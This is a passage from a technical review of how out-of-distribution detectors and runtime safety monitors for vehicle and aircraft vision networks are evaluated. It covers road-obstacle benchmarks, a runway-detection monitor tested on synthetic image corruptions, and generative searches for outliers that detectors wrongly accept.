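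The change between March and June suggests that the order differs because the feature-based detectors were probably responding to marks left by the pasting. By June, the organisers had improved the pasting by matching colours to the scene and adding blur and glow. Both feature-based detectors in the table then did much worse, while the other four did as well as before or better. The objects had changed too, but harder objects should have hurt the other detectors as well. The order of the 11 variants also moved closer to their order on real objects, with the rank correlation rising from 0.51 to 0.69 (1 means identical orders).

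In January 2020, the organisers also began pasting ordinary cars and people into the pictures, so that signs of pasting no longer revealed which objects were outliers. This did not affect the feature-based detectors, which suggests that the June improvements had already removed most of the problem. Anyone comparing scores on pasted objects therefore needs to know which version the tester used. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fishyscapes* lists three versions of the validation set: "not blended", "slightly blended" and "well blended".

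Pasting artefacts do not explain the whole gap. The objects in Lost and Found are usually very small, and the pictures show car parks, industrial areas and quiet residential streets, unlike most Cityscapes scenes. Some detectors raised false alarms on these unfamiliar backgrounds.

Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, left Static out of their comparison because many detectors now train on Cityscapes pictures with pasted objects. Such a detector may learn to recognise pasting, which would raise its score on Static.

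Recent results show that a high score on Static still doesn't guarantee one on real objects. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, the existing detector Mask2Anomaly had an AUROC of 98.3% on Static but 93.6% on the real objects in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where its average precision was only 46.0%. The paper's new method raised the AUROC on Static by just 0.4 points, but raised average precision on the real objects to 69.5%. However, the detector in *OoDDINO* (2025) scored almost as well on real objects (93.1%) as on Static (95.3%).

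Results on one set of real objects may not carry over to another either. Chan and colleagues found that the feature-density detector scored 61.7% on a cleaned version of Lost and Found but 0.8% on their obstacle track, barely above a random guess. They attribute such failures to the unfamiliar road surfaces. Shoeb and colleagues compared RbA, a detector trained with examples of outliers, with PixOOD, which was trained without them. RbA scored higher on the obstacle track (95.1% to 88.9%) but lower on the cleaned Lost and Found (79.3% to 85.1%).

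### Pixel scores and missed objects

The best detectors have improved a good deal since SegmentMeIfYouCan appeared. In 2021, the top average precision was 85.5% on the anomaly track and 85.1% on the obstacle track. In March 2025, Shoeb and colleagues listed RbA at 95.1% on the obstacle track. In July 2026, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* reported 92.8% on the anomaly track for a detector that needs no retraining.

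These scores count pixels, so large objects dominate them. Suppose a test contains one overturned lorry that covers 100,000 pixels and 10 bricks that cover 200 pixels each. A detector that marks the whole lorry and none of the bricks has caught 98% of the unknown pixels but missed 10 of the 11 objects.

Chan and colleagues therefore also counted objects. They treated an obstacle as found if it and the marked region overlapped by more than a quarter of the total area they covered. Even by this lenient rule, the detector that scored 85.1% on the obstacle track missed 136 of 388 obstacles and marked 151 false ones. RbA had the best pixel score in the 2025 comparison but came fifth on a combined measure of missed and false objects, scoring 57.4% to the leader's 78.4%.

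### Known classes on unfamiliar streets

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested how well a detector performs when the place and camera are new but the classes stay the same. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on that dataset and three others: KITTI-360 and A2D2, both from Germany, and BDD100K, from which they used pictures taken in the United States and Israel.

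The detector computes a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel. Let o be the network's list of 19 class outputs at the pixel and c the class it predicts. From correctly classified training pixels of class c, the researchers calculated the average output μ_c and the covariance matrix S_c. The score is

d = √[(o − μ_c) S_c⁻¹ (o − μ_c)ᵀ]

The detector rejects the pixel's label if d is too large. Henriksson and colleagues defined error as one minus the overlap between the predicted and true regions (their intersection divided by their union). Their example safety requirement was an error of at most 15%, with the network keeping its labels for at least half of the pixels. Each cell below gives the error before rejection, then the share of pixels kept when rejection had reduced the error to 15%.

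| Test pictures | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet version | DeepLab, ResNet version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation part | 18%; 99% kept | 20%; 98% kept | 19%; 99% kept |
| KITTI-360, training part | 26%; 95% kept | 28%; 62% kept | 24%; 98% kept |
| KITTI-360, validation part | 27%; 86% kept | 29%; 46% kept | 25%; 93% kept |
| A2D2 | 41%; 0.3% kept | 47%; 0.01% kept | 31%; 43% kept |
| BDD100K, United States | 53%; 0.1% kept | 52%; 0.1% kept | 43%; 0.6% kept |
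| BDD100K, Israel | 55%; 0.2% kept | 58%; 0.01% kept | 43%; 0.1% kept |

On the validation part of KITTI-360, the ResNet version cut its error from 25% to 15% by discarding 7% of the pixels, which is a good trade. On BDD100K, every network had to discard almost the whole image. Even the best network would have needed an error limit of about 29% to keep half of the pixels. PSPNet made the fewest errors on Cityscapes, but the ResNet version did best on all the other sets, so performance on familiar streets would have been a poor guide for choosing a network.

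The trade-off would probably be worse in a car, because the researchers adapted the thresholds to each picture, trying 60 between its lowest and highest distance. They call this infeasible in operation and chose it to show the detector at its best. For PSPNet, stricter rejection sometimes raised the error, because the detector discarded correct labels and kept wrong ones.

The study also cannot separate the effect of location from that of equipment and labelling. Some BDD100K cameras do not face forward, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does. All the scored pixels belong to known classes, so the results are evidence about whether a detector rejects labels that are likely to be wrong, but not about whether it detects unknown objects, such as a mattress on the road.

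### From a leaderboard to a safety claim

A top score on the obstacle track does not establish that a detector finds nearly all unknown obstacles, because the track's 388 obstacles cover only 31 kinds of object, in eight settings. Even if those 31 kinds were a random sample of everything that turns up on roads, and the detector found every one, it could still miss up to 9% of all kinds, at 95% confidence. The researchers chose objects that they could obtain and safely put on a road, so the sample is not random.

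How often each kind of object appears in a test set matters as much as which kinds are included. For example, a hypothetical detector misses 2% of toys and 40% of tyre fragments. It misses 5.8% of objects on a test set with nine toys for every tyre fragment, but 32.4% on a motorway where four out of five objects are tyre fragments and the rest are toys, even though its miss rate for each kind of object is unchanged. None of these road-obstacle test sets gives the proportions found on real roads.

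False-alarm rates are just as hard to carry over from these test sets to driving. A car drives for hours on clear roads, but every picture in the anomaly track contains an unknown object, and Blum and colleagues removed the Lost and Found pictures that had none. At the threshold that caught 95% of unknown pixels on the obstacle track, RbA wrongly flagged 0.08% of ordinary road pixels. That is about 650 pixels per picture on average, while the smallest real obstacles in the track cover about 50. The car might rarely brake for nothing if the false pixels cluster in a few pictures, but it could not drive at all if they form a small patch in every picture.

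Chan and colleagues say that their benchmark cannot certify fitness for real-world use, and that its scale is "still not even close to sufficient" to represent every type of anomaly. A developer can still use it to reject a detector that misses a third of the test obstacles. To turn the results for each kind of object into a miss rate for a particular road, the developer would need a count of the objects vehicles encounter there. There would still be no results for untested kinds.

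## A runway detector tested on synthetic image corruptions

Weather and sensor faults are easier to imitate than road obstacles, because software can add fog, blur or noise to existing pictures. These synthetic corruptions stand in for covariate shifts, and the pictures don't need new labels. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used them in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* to test monitors for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft.

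The network is a small version of YOLOv5, the object-detection network in SMIRK, and it draws a box around the runway. The pictures come from LARD, a dataset rendered mostly from Google Earth. The researchers kept only the 7,868 of its 12,212 training pictures that showed the runway from within the intended approach path. The 2,212 ordinary test pictures show 79 runways that do not appear in the training pictures, and some show the runway from outside the approach path.

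Three monitors work in sequence:

1. The conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with six fixed ranges. The aircraft must, for example, be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and roll no more than 10° to either side.
2. The image monitor compares four statistics of the picture with ranges learned from the training pictures.
3. The feature monitor acts after the network has run. It compares values in the network's last layer with those recorded for correct detections, so it is a neuron-range method.

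Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that use only the input, like the image monitor. An alarm based on the network's internal values could be caused by an unusual image or by the network misreading a normal one. They therefore class the feature monitor, along with most published OOD detectors, as an "out-of-model-scope" monitor, which detects signs of a wrong prediction.

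### Four statistics and their ranges

The image monitor follows a design that Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built for a drone that checks a landing site for people. It computes four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Brightness** is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by the maximum of 255. A very low value suggests underexposure.
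- **Saturation** is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255. Haze lowers it.
- **Entropy** stands in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8. A picture in one shade scores 0, a picture that is half black and half white scores 0.125, and one that uses all 256 shades equally scores 1.
- **Edges** is the share of pixels that differ clearly from their neighbours. The software applies a Laplace filter, which measures local change, and counts every pixel with a filtered value of at least 25.

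To learn the ranges, the software computes the four statistics for every training picture. It then fits each statistic with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and cuts off the extremes, for instance at the 1% quantile. In operation, the monitor rejects a picture if any of the four statistics falls outside its range.

Checking each statistic against its own range cannot reveal an unusual combination of normal values, such as a bright picture with few edges. Torens and colleagues therefore also describe a version that uses the Mahalanobis distance, but Dario and colleagues used the simple one. The statistics also give almost no information about what the picture shows. Shuffling all its pixels would leave brightness, saturation and entropy unchanged, and a lorry parked on a distant runway would barely change any of the four statistics. Dario and colleagues accept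 that detecting unfamiliar content requires more complex methods, and did not test for it.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues graded the monitors with three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplified form they used, each is a share of all test pictures:

- **Safety gain** is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the picture.
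- **Residual hazard** is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the picture.
- **Availability cost** is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the picture.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. The network makes an error if it misses the runway or draws a false box. A box is correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover.

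The last column of the table, derived from the published figures, gives the network's error rate on the pictures that the system still uses.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Feature | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
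| Conditions and feature | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, with an availability cost of 0.311. But they rejected 41% of the pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have lowered residual hazard to about 0.120, because it falls whenever a system uses fewer pictures. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures that remained.

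The image monitor contributed almost nothing here. It rejected about 420 pictures, and the network was wrong on about 91 of them (22%). A random 420 pictures would have included about 85 errors. The feature monitor did much better, with the network wrong on 38% of the pictures it rejected. Adding the image monitor to the other two did not reduce the error rate among accepted pictures.

The image monitor also rejected 19% of ordinary pictures. If each of its four ranges cuts off 1% at each end, together they should reject at most 8% of pictures that resemble the training set. The training pictures showed only 22 runways, which may be too few to capture how much airports and their surroundings vary.

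The combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected pictures randomly and independently would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the availability they achieved is too low for a safety-critical system.

### Five corruptions at three strengths

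The corruptions come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that presents a benchmark for image classifiers. The benchmark has 15 corruptions, each at five strengths. They include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes such as extra brightness, lower contrast and JPEG compression. Dario and colleagues applied five of the 15 corruptions to all 2,212 test pictures, each at three strengths. The experiment did not use the conditions monitor, because the corruptions left the recorded position and attitude of the aircraft unchanged.

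In the table, the two numbers for the image monitor's rejections are its safety gain and its availability cost.

| Corruption and strength | Network errors | Rejected by image monitor (network wrong + right) | Hazard left by image monitor | Hazard left by feature monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0.041 + 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.162 |
| Brightness 1 | 0.281 | 0.238 + 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.215 |
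| Brightness 2 | 0.451 | 0.446 + 0.537 | 0.005 | 0.323 |
| Brightness 3 | 0.605 | 0.605 + 0.395 | 0 | 0.401 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 0.246 | 0.073 + 0.267 | 0.173 | 0.192 |
| Defocus blur 2 | 0.421 | 0.421 + 0.579 | 0 | 0.327 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 0.616 | 0.616 + 0.384 | 0 | 0.486 |
| Fog 1 | 0.242 | 0.089 + 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.192 |
| Fog 2 | 0.261 | 0.199 + 0.587 | 0.062 | 0.204 |
| Fog 3 | 0.293 | 0.281 + 0.666 | 0.012 | 0.213 |
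| Frosted blur 1 | 0.272 | 0.052 + 0.144 | 0.220 | 0.223 |
| Frosted blur 2 | 0.386 | 0.060 + 0.134 | 0.327 | 0.326 |
| Frosted blur 3 | 0.407 | 0.284 + 0.433 | 0.124 | 0.324 |
| Gaussian noise 1 | 0.319 | 0.319 + 0.679 | 0 | 0.280 |
| Gaussian noise 2 | 0.600 | 0.600 + 0.400 | 0 | 0.563 |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 0.816 | 0.816 + 0.184 | 0 | 0.769 |

Dario and colleagues describe the image monitor as effective at rejecting corrupted pictures, and most rows support this. But with defocus blur at strength 2, the monitor left no hazard only because it rejected every picture, including the 57.9% on which the network was right. It also rejected everything, or very nearly everything, at the highest brightness, the strongest defocus blur and every level of noise. Rejecting everything is sensible when noise makes the network wrong on 82% of pictures, but harder to defend at the weakest noise level, where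 the network was right on 68%.

Frosted blur at strength 2, by contrast, nearly doubled the network's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the pictures, about the same share as without any corruption. The resulting hazard was 0.327. Frosted blur imitates a view through rough glass by swapping pixels with close neighbours. This hardly changes average brightness or colour, and the displaced pixels may create enough new edges to replace those that blurring removes.

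The other four corruptions directly alter what the monitor measures. Extra brightness raises the average grey value, defocus blur removes edges, noise creates them, and fog washes out colour and contrast. Torens and colleagues chose the statistics to filter out pictures with low contrast, blur, bad exposure or sensor noise. Success on these corruptions therefore confirms that the monitor works as intended, but it is little evidence that the monitor would detect a shift that leaves the four statistics unchanged, just as detecting known outliers is little evidence that a detector will catch unknown ones.

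The image monitor was also poor at separating good predictions from bad ones among images with the same corruption. For weak defocus blur, the two weaker fogs and all three frosted blurs, the network was right more often on the images the monitor rejected than on those it accepted.

The feature monitor failed differently. Under the strongest noise, it rejected only 13% of the pictures, and the network was right on most of the rejected pictures. The monitor probably rejected so few because it checks the values behind each box the network draws. If noise hides the runway so well that the network draws no box, the monitor has nothing to check.

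### Should a monitor catch errors or unfamiliar pictures?

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should be judged only against the network's errors. A perfect monitor would reject everything outside the model's scope and nothing else. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, uses the same standard.

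One reason is that nobody can say exactly where "out-of-distribution" begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs step by step, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. No step clearly marks where the pictures stop being normal, but anyone with the labels can check whether each prediction was right.

The main experiment tested how safe a system would be with a perfect OOD detector, simulated by using the test labels to reject every outlier and accept every normal picture. It used two network designs and 27 outlier sets, which contained new kinds of object, changed appearance or deliberate attacks. Even when the outliers were new objects, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on normal pictures. With changed appearance, it missed a larger share and also rejected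 many correct predictions. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether they were scored on detecting outliers or on catching errors, so a developer who picked one by its OOD score might not get the one that catches the most errors.

Guérin and colleagues also suggest recording the normal ranges for neuron-range monitors only from training pictures that the network gets right. Across all tests, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. Dario and colleagues used the same rule for their feature monitor.

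Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is a precaution. A network may read a foggy picture correctly, but if its developers have no evidence about fog, they have no grounds to rely on that answer. An error count also applies only to one network and one set of test pictures, so retraining the network can change which pictures the monitor should reject. A monitor that uses the network's internal values, as the image monitor does not, can fail along with the network, as the noise results suggest. Dario and colleagues add that a high rejection rate is acceptable because corrupted pictures are fairly rare. How rare foggy pictures are depends on the airport, and their test gives no data on how often corruptions occur.

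How well the image monitor handled fog depends on the standard used to judge it. The runway system's stated operating domain is clear daylight without fog or rain, although the conditions monitor cannot check this because LARD doesn't record weather. By Cheng and colleagues' domain requirement, the image monitor failed to flag 60% of the images with the weakest fog, but was right to discard correct predictions in thicker fog. Discarding those predictions is its main fault under the error-based rule.

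The two views are partly compatible. Ferreira and colleagues share the error-based view, but they still insist that a test include every threat the safety analysis has identified, because a monitor may catch errors well under one threat and badly under another, as the difference between defocus blur and frosted blur shows.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another meaning for "out of model scope". A monitor would reject a picture if the network's internal representation of it lacks the meaningful features on which the network's answer normally depends. This is meant to catch pictures that look valid but produce a confident answer for the wrong reasons.

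### From wrong pictures to accidents

Counting images treats every error as equally dangerous. Guerin and colleagues originally defined the three measures more broadly, by comparing what happens to the whole system after each prediction. Safety gain is the expected improvement in safety from adding the monitor, residual hazard is the remaining safety gap between the monitored system and one with perfect perception, and availability cost is the loss of mission progress.

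They tried both approaches in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or if detection boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The tests covered 53 runs with smoke, sun flare, dropped pixels and other faults. Measured image by image, the results looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Measured by collisions and driving time, the safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075 and the availability cost was 0.800, meaning that the monitor prevented half of the accidents but removed 80% of the driving time. A single alarm ended a run, so even a few false alarms could keep the car from driving.

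False alarms can also reduce safety. In a second example, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor that rejected a safe site could leave it with only worse ones. The broader definition accounts for this by allowing safety gain to be negative. The runway study's simplified version counts every false alarm as lost availability, which is reasonable only if the aircraft has a safe alternative when the monitor rejects a picture.

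If the outcome depends on the whole system, a tester needs to know which corruptions cause accidents. *SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that searches for them in CARLA. The tool has 175 perturbations, which span 15 categories and various strengths. These form thousands of pairs, too many to simulate one by one, so the tool uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidates and keeps the ones that score best. The tool then applies the selected perturbations to every frame of a simulated drive and records any hazards. *SiMOOD* reports that this finds a set of hazards at least ten times faster.

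Some perturbations caused a hazard on their own. The car hit a fallen tree that the network had not detected, and in heavy smoke it hit a pedestrian. Condensation on the lens produced a false detection. The more useful discovery was a pair of perturbations that caused a hazard only when combined, even at lower strength. The runway study applied one corruption at a time, so it could not have found such a case.

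The experiments used one object-detection network and variations of one fixed scenario. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a newer tool, also combines image perturbations with evolutionary search and works with several simulators. Both tools search only among programmed perturbations, so they can find unforeseen combinations and consequences but not an unforeseen kind of fault.

### Synthetic corruptions and real conditions

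The best direct comparison of synthetic corruptions with real weather concerns networks rather than monitors. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on both the 15 synthetic corruptions at medium strength and ACDC, a set of real street pictures taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They then calculated the correlation between the networks' scores on the two kinds of test, where 1 would be perfect.

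| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average is a reliable proxy for comparing networks. The agreement is uneven for individual conditions, and synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. A high correlation also shows only that networks that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. They could still make more errors in one test than in the other, and a residual hazard is supposed to measure how many errors they make.

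Earlier work on image classifiers was less encouraging. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found no synthetic shift that correlated highly with all the natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others, so a developer should not assume that any five corruptions will predict it well.

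The poor match for fog has a physical reason. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that benchmark fog is an image transformation designed to stress a model, while physical simulations account for depth, lighting and the scattering of light. On a landing approach, real fog can hide a runway 3 nautical miles away and leave the ground below the aircraft clear. Synthetic haze over the whole picture may greatly change the image statistics while barely hiding the runway. That would fit the results for fog at strength 3, where the monitor rejected 95% of the pictures but the network's error rate had risen only from 20% to 29%.

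More realistic pictures do not necessarily solve the problem for a monitor. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a jury of vision-language models accepted rain added by the best image-editing model as often as real rain. The edited pictures still differed from real ones in feature space, partly because the rain had been added to clear-day scenes. A feature-based monitor could respond to that difference instead of the rain. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, calibrates the image statistics of its synthetic rain and snow against real pictures, but states that this does not show that robustness results carry over to real weather.

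There is some evidence that monitors can transfer from synthetic corruptions to real ones. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on random sequences of synthetic blur, noise and compression, and report that it also separated real bad-weather pictures from clear ones. They set its threshold on clean pictures and warn that a different camera may require a new threshold.

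Torens and colleagues tested the four statistics on a simulated sensor fault by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens for the last of 12 drone flights. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, but the edge value never rose above 0.01, whereas it had never fallen below 0.1 on the normal flights used for comparison. A range for the edge value would have completely separated the taped flight from the normal ones. This agrees with the runway monitor's results on stronger defocus blur, although the test covered one fault, one camera and one airfield.

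The runway monitors have had no comparable test. Dario and colleagues left out LARD's real landing footage because their network was trained only on synthetic images. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) point out in *LARD 2.0* that virtual globes such as Google Earth cannot simulate clouds or changing weather. Their new version of the dataset adds two flight simulators that can, but its images still show only good weather so that the sources remain comparable. A developer could use those simulators to render fog that thickens with distance, then test the monitors on footage from real approaches in poor visibility.

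## Searching a generative model for outliers the detector accepts

Dario and colleagues chose their corruptions before they ran the runway monitors, and the road-obstacle sets also use objects chosen in advance. A tester can instead produce outliers with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new images like those in a collection, and search them for the images that the detector accepts most readily. This gives the tester a continuous range of variations to search, rather than the fixed set of programmed faults that *SiMOOD* searched.

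Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) call this approach Evaluation-via-Generation in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*. Their premise is that even a test set with one kind of outlier has gaps. A set of cat photographs cannot contain every combination of eye colour and fur colour, so a detector might catch every cat in the set and still accept another cat with unusual colouring. The search is meant to fill these gaps, not to extend the test to other kinds of outlier, such as dogs.

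### How the search works

The normal images were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the outliers were house numbers or faces of celebrities. For each detector, the search had five steps:

1. The tester trains a generator g on the outlier set. It turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image g(z). Yoon and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones. Each code had 64 numbers.
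2. The tester rescales the detector's outlier score s so that normal images have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. The tester defines a target distribution over the codes, p(z) = (1/c) exp(−s(g(z))/T), where c is a constant that makes the total probability one. The temperature T, here 1, controls how strongly the distribution favours low scores. At this temperature, a code whose image scores three units lower is about 20 times as likely.
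4. The tester samples from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts from a random code, changes the code slightly at random and scores the new image. If the score is lower, the search moves to the new code. If it is higher by Δ, the search moves there with probability exp(−Δ/T), which is 37% for one unit and 14% for two.
5. After 2,000 steps, the tester keeps the image with the lowest score. The whole procedure runs from 5,000 different starting codes.

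The occasional moves to a higher score matter because a search that only ever moved downhill would stop at the first image whose close neighbours all score higher. In a comparison, a simple downhill method did get stuck in this way. (The paper's appendix prints the acceptance rule with the opposite sign, which would steer the search towards images the detector rejects. The version above is the one that fits the target distribution.)

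The tester needs only the detector's scores, not its internal workings, and can replace the generator with simpler transformations of an existing outlier. Yoon and colleagues also searched over five numbers that rotate, shift, enlarge and slant the outlier, and over four that change its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

They report the AUROC between the 5,000 kept images and 10,000 normal ones, and a measure they call MinRank. MinRank is how many of 10,000 normal images score lower than the most acceptable outlier found in 1,000 searches. A perfect detector would have a MinRank of 10,000.

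### Near-perfect detectors under search

Yoon and colleagues first tried the search on three detectors known to wrongly accept blurry or nearly single-coloured images. The search found such images, which suggests that it works. They then tested detectors that do well on house numbers. The table gives the AUROC for six of these, followed by the MinRank on generated images.

| Detector | Fixed test set | Rotated or stretched | Recoloured | Generated | MinRank |
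|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI, features learned by comparing altered copies of images | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 | 6,866 |
| Outlier Exposure, a classifier trained to be unsure about known outliers | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 | 1,774 |
| ATOM, a classifier trained on difficult and attacked outliers | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 | 1,522 |
| SNGP, a classifier designed to preserve distances between images | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 | 0 |
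| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 | 2 |
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.935 | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.005 | 0 |

The first five scored within 0.005 of each other on the fixed set, but their scores under search ranged from 0.169 to 0.893. The Mahalanobis distance had an advantage on the fixed set because its developers' procedure uses 1,000 images of house numbers to set some of its weights. CSI did best on generated house numbers, but its AUROC on generated faces was 0.484, while ATOM's was 0.771.

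An AUROC computed after a search can be low even when the detector rarely fails. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts one generated image in 2,000. On a fixed set of 5,000 images, it would miss two or three, and its AUROC would be almost perfect. But 2,000 independent draws would include at least one such image 63% of the time, so even a random search of that length would find a failure from most starting points. The low figures in the table are evidence that outliers the detector accepts exist and are easy to find, but they are not miss rates.

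MinRank is easier to relate to a threshold. To reject every house number that the search found, CSI would also have to reject 31% of normal images, and SNGP would have to reject all of them. Part of the problem was already present in the fixed set of real house numbers, where CSI had the best MinRank, 8,208. At the usual 95% threshold, every detector would therefore have accepted at least one of those images.

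The failures had patterns that a developer could investigate. The Mahalanobis distance accepted pink and cyan images, and another detector repeatedly accepted faces of blonde white women. Detectors of similar design tended to fail on the same images. CSI and Outlier Exposure, which work very differently, each rejected the outliers that the other had accepted. This suggests that a vehicle could combine two detectors that work differently, but the tester would then have to search again for outliers that both accept.

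Some of the images that lowered these scores looked like noise rather than house numbers or faces. The generator produces realistic images from ordinary random codes, but the search sometimes reached codes that gave unrealistic ones. Yoon and colleagues could not prevent this and kept the images because noise is clearly not a CIFAR-10 photograph. But accepting noise is a different fault from accepting an unusual house number, so a developer would need to count the two separately.

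### Defining an unknown by constraints

Yoon and colleagues need a set of outliers to train the generator. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) starts from the normal images alone and states what an outlier should be like. A "near" outlier has to look similar to the training images but mean something different.

They turn each half of this definition into a number. For appearance, they use LPIPS, which measures how differently a standard image network represents two images at several of its layers. For meaning, they use the disagreement among several classifiers trained on the normal images. If p₁ to p_K are the class probabilities from K classifiers, p̄ is their average and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, the disagreement is

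MI = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

If one of two classifiers is certain an image shows a cat and the other is certain it shows a lorry, H(p̄) is 0.69 and each classifier's entropy is 0, so MI is 0.69. If both are undecided between cat and lorry, MI is 0 because they agree.

The generator is again a GAN, but its training also rewards a small LPIPS distance to the training images and a high MI. The researchers then keep only images whose MI falls within a band, 0.2 to 0.6 for CIFAR-10, because an image below the band might show a known class and one above it no longer looks like the training data.

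| Normal images | Network | AUROC on standard outliers | AUROC on near outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ResNet-18 | 0.992 (clothing) | 0.732 |
| CIFAR-10 | large vision transformer | 0.998 (house numbers), 0.987 (CIFAR-100) | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-100 | five ResNet-50 networks | 0.827 (house numbers), 0.813 (CIFAR-10) | 0.572 |
| ImageNet | large vision transformer | 0.914 (ImageNet-O) | 0.847 |

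All these detectors use the entropy of the predicted class probabilities as their score. The drop on ImageNet may be larger than it looks, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in a fifth of ImageNet-O, which lowers the comparison figure. However, part of each drop comes from the selection, because the upper end of the band removes the images on which the classifiers disagree most, and those are probably the easiest to detect.

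The generator does not use the detector under test, so every detector gets the same images and the AUROC has its ordinary meaning. This makes the method better for comparing detectors but worse for finding a particular detector's weakness.

Mukhoti and colleagues report that networks rank in broadly the same order on near outliers as on standard ones, and suggest that testers might not need real outliers. The evidence from these rankings is thin. On ImageNet, four transformers ranked in the same order on both tests, which would happen by chance one time in 24. On CIFAR-10, the transformer that did best on house numbers came last of the four on near outliers, though all four scored within two percentage points of each other. The training results support the suggestion better. A network trained on near outliers detected a separate set of real photographs with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with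 0.831 after training on real CIFAR-10 outliers and 0.795 without training on any outliers.

The near outliers contain patches of familiar objects in an odd arrangement, so they do not look like real things. The researchers argue that this does not matter as long as an image has the required properties. It matters more for a vehicle, because the unfamiliar things its camera records will be real objects, such as horses and fallen cargo.

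### Inpainted objects on real streets

Diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, can place a recognisable object in a real picture of a road scene. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text description. In inpainting, the model fills only a chosen region and takes the surroundings into account, so the new object can match the light and cast a shadow, which a cut-and-paste object usually cannot.

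de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, automated this. A segmentation model that accepts text finds "the road", and the software picks a random region on it. Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model, then fills the region in response to a phrase such as "a good photo of a sheep". The segmentation model looks for the sheep, and the software discards the picture if it finds none. Otherwise, it labels the sheep's pixels and blends only the object and its edges into the original picture.

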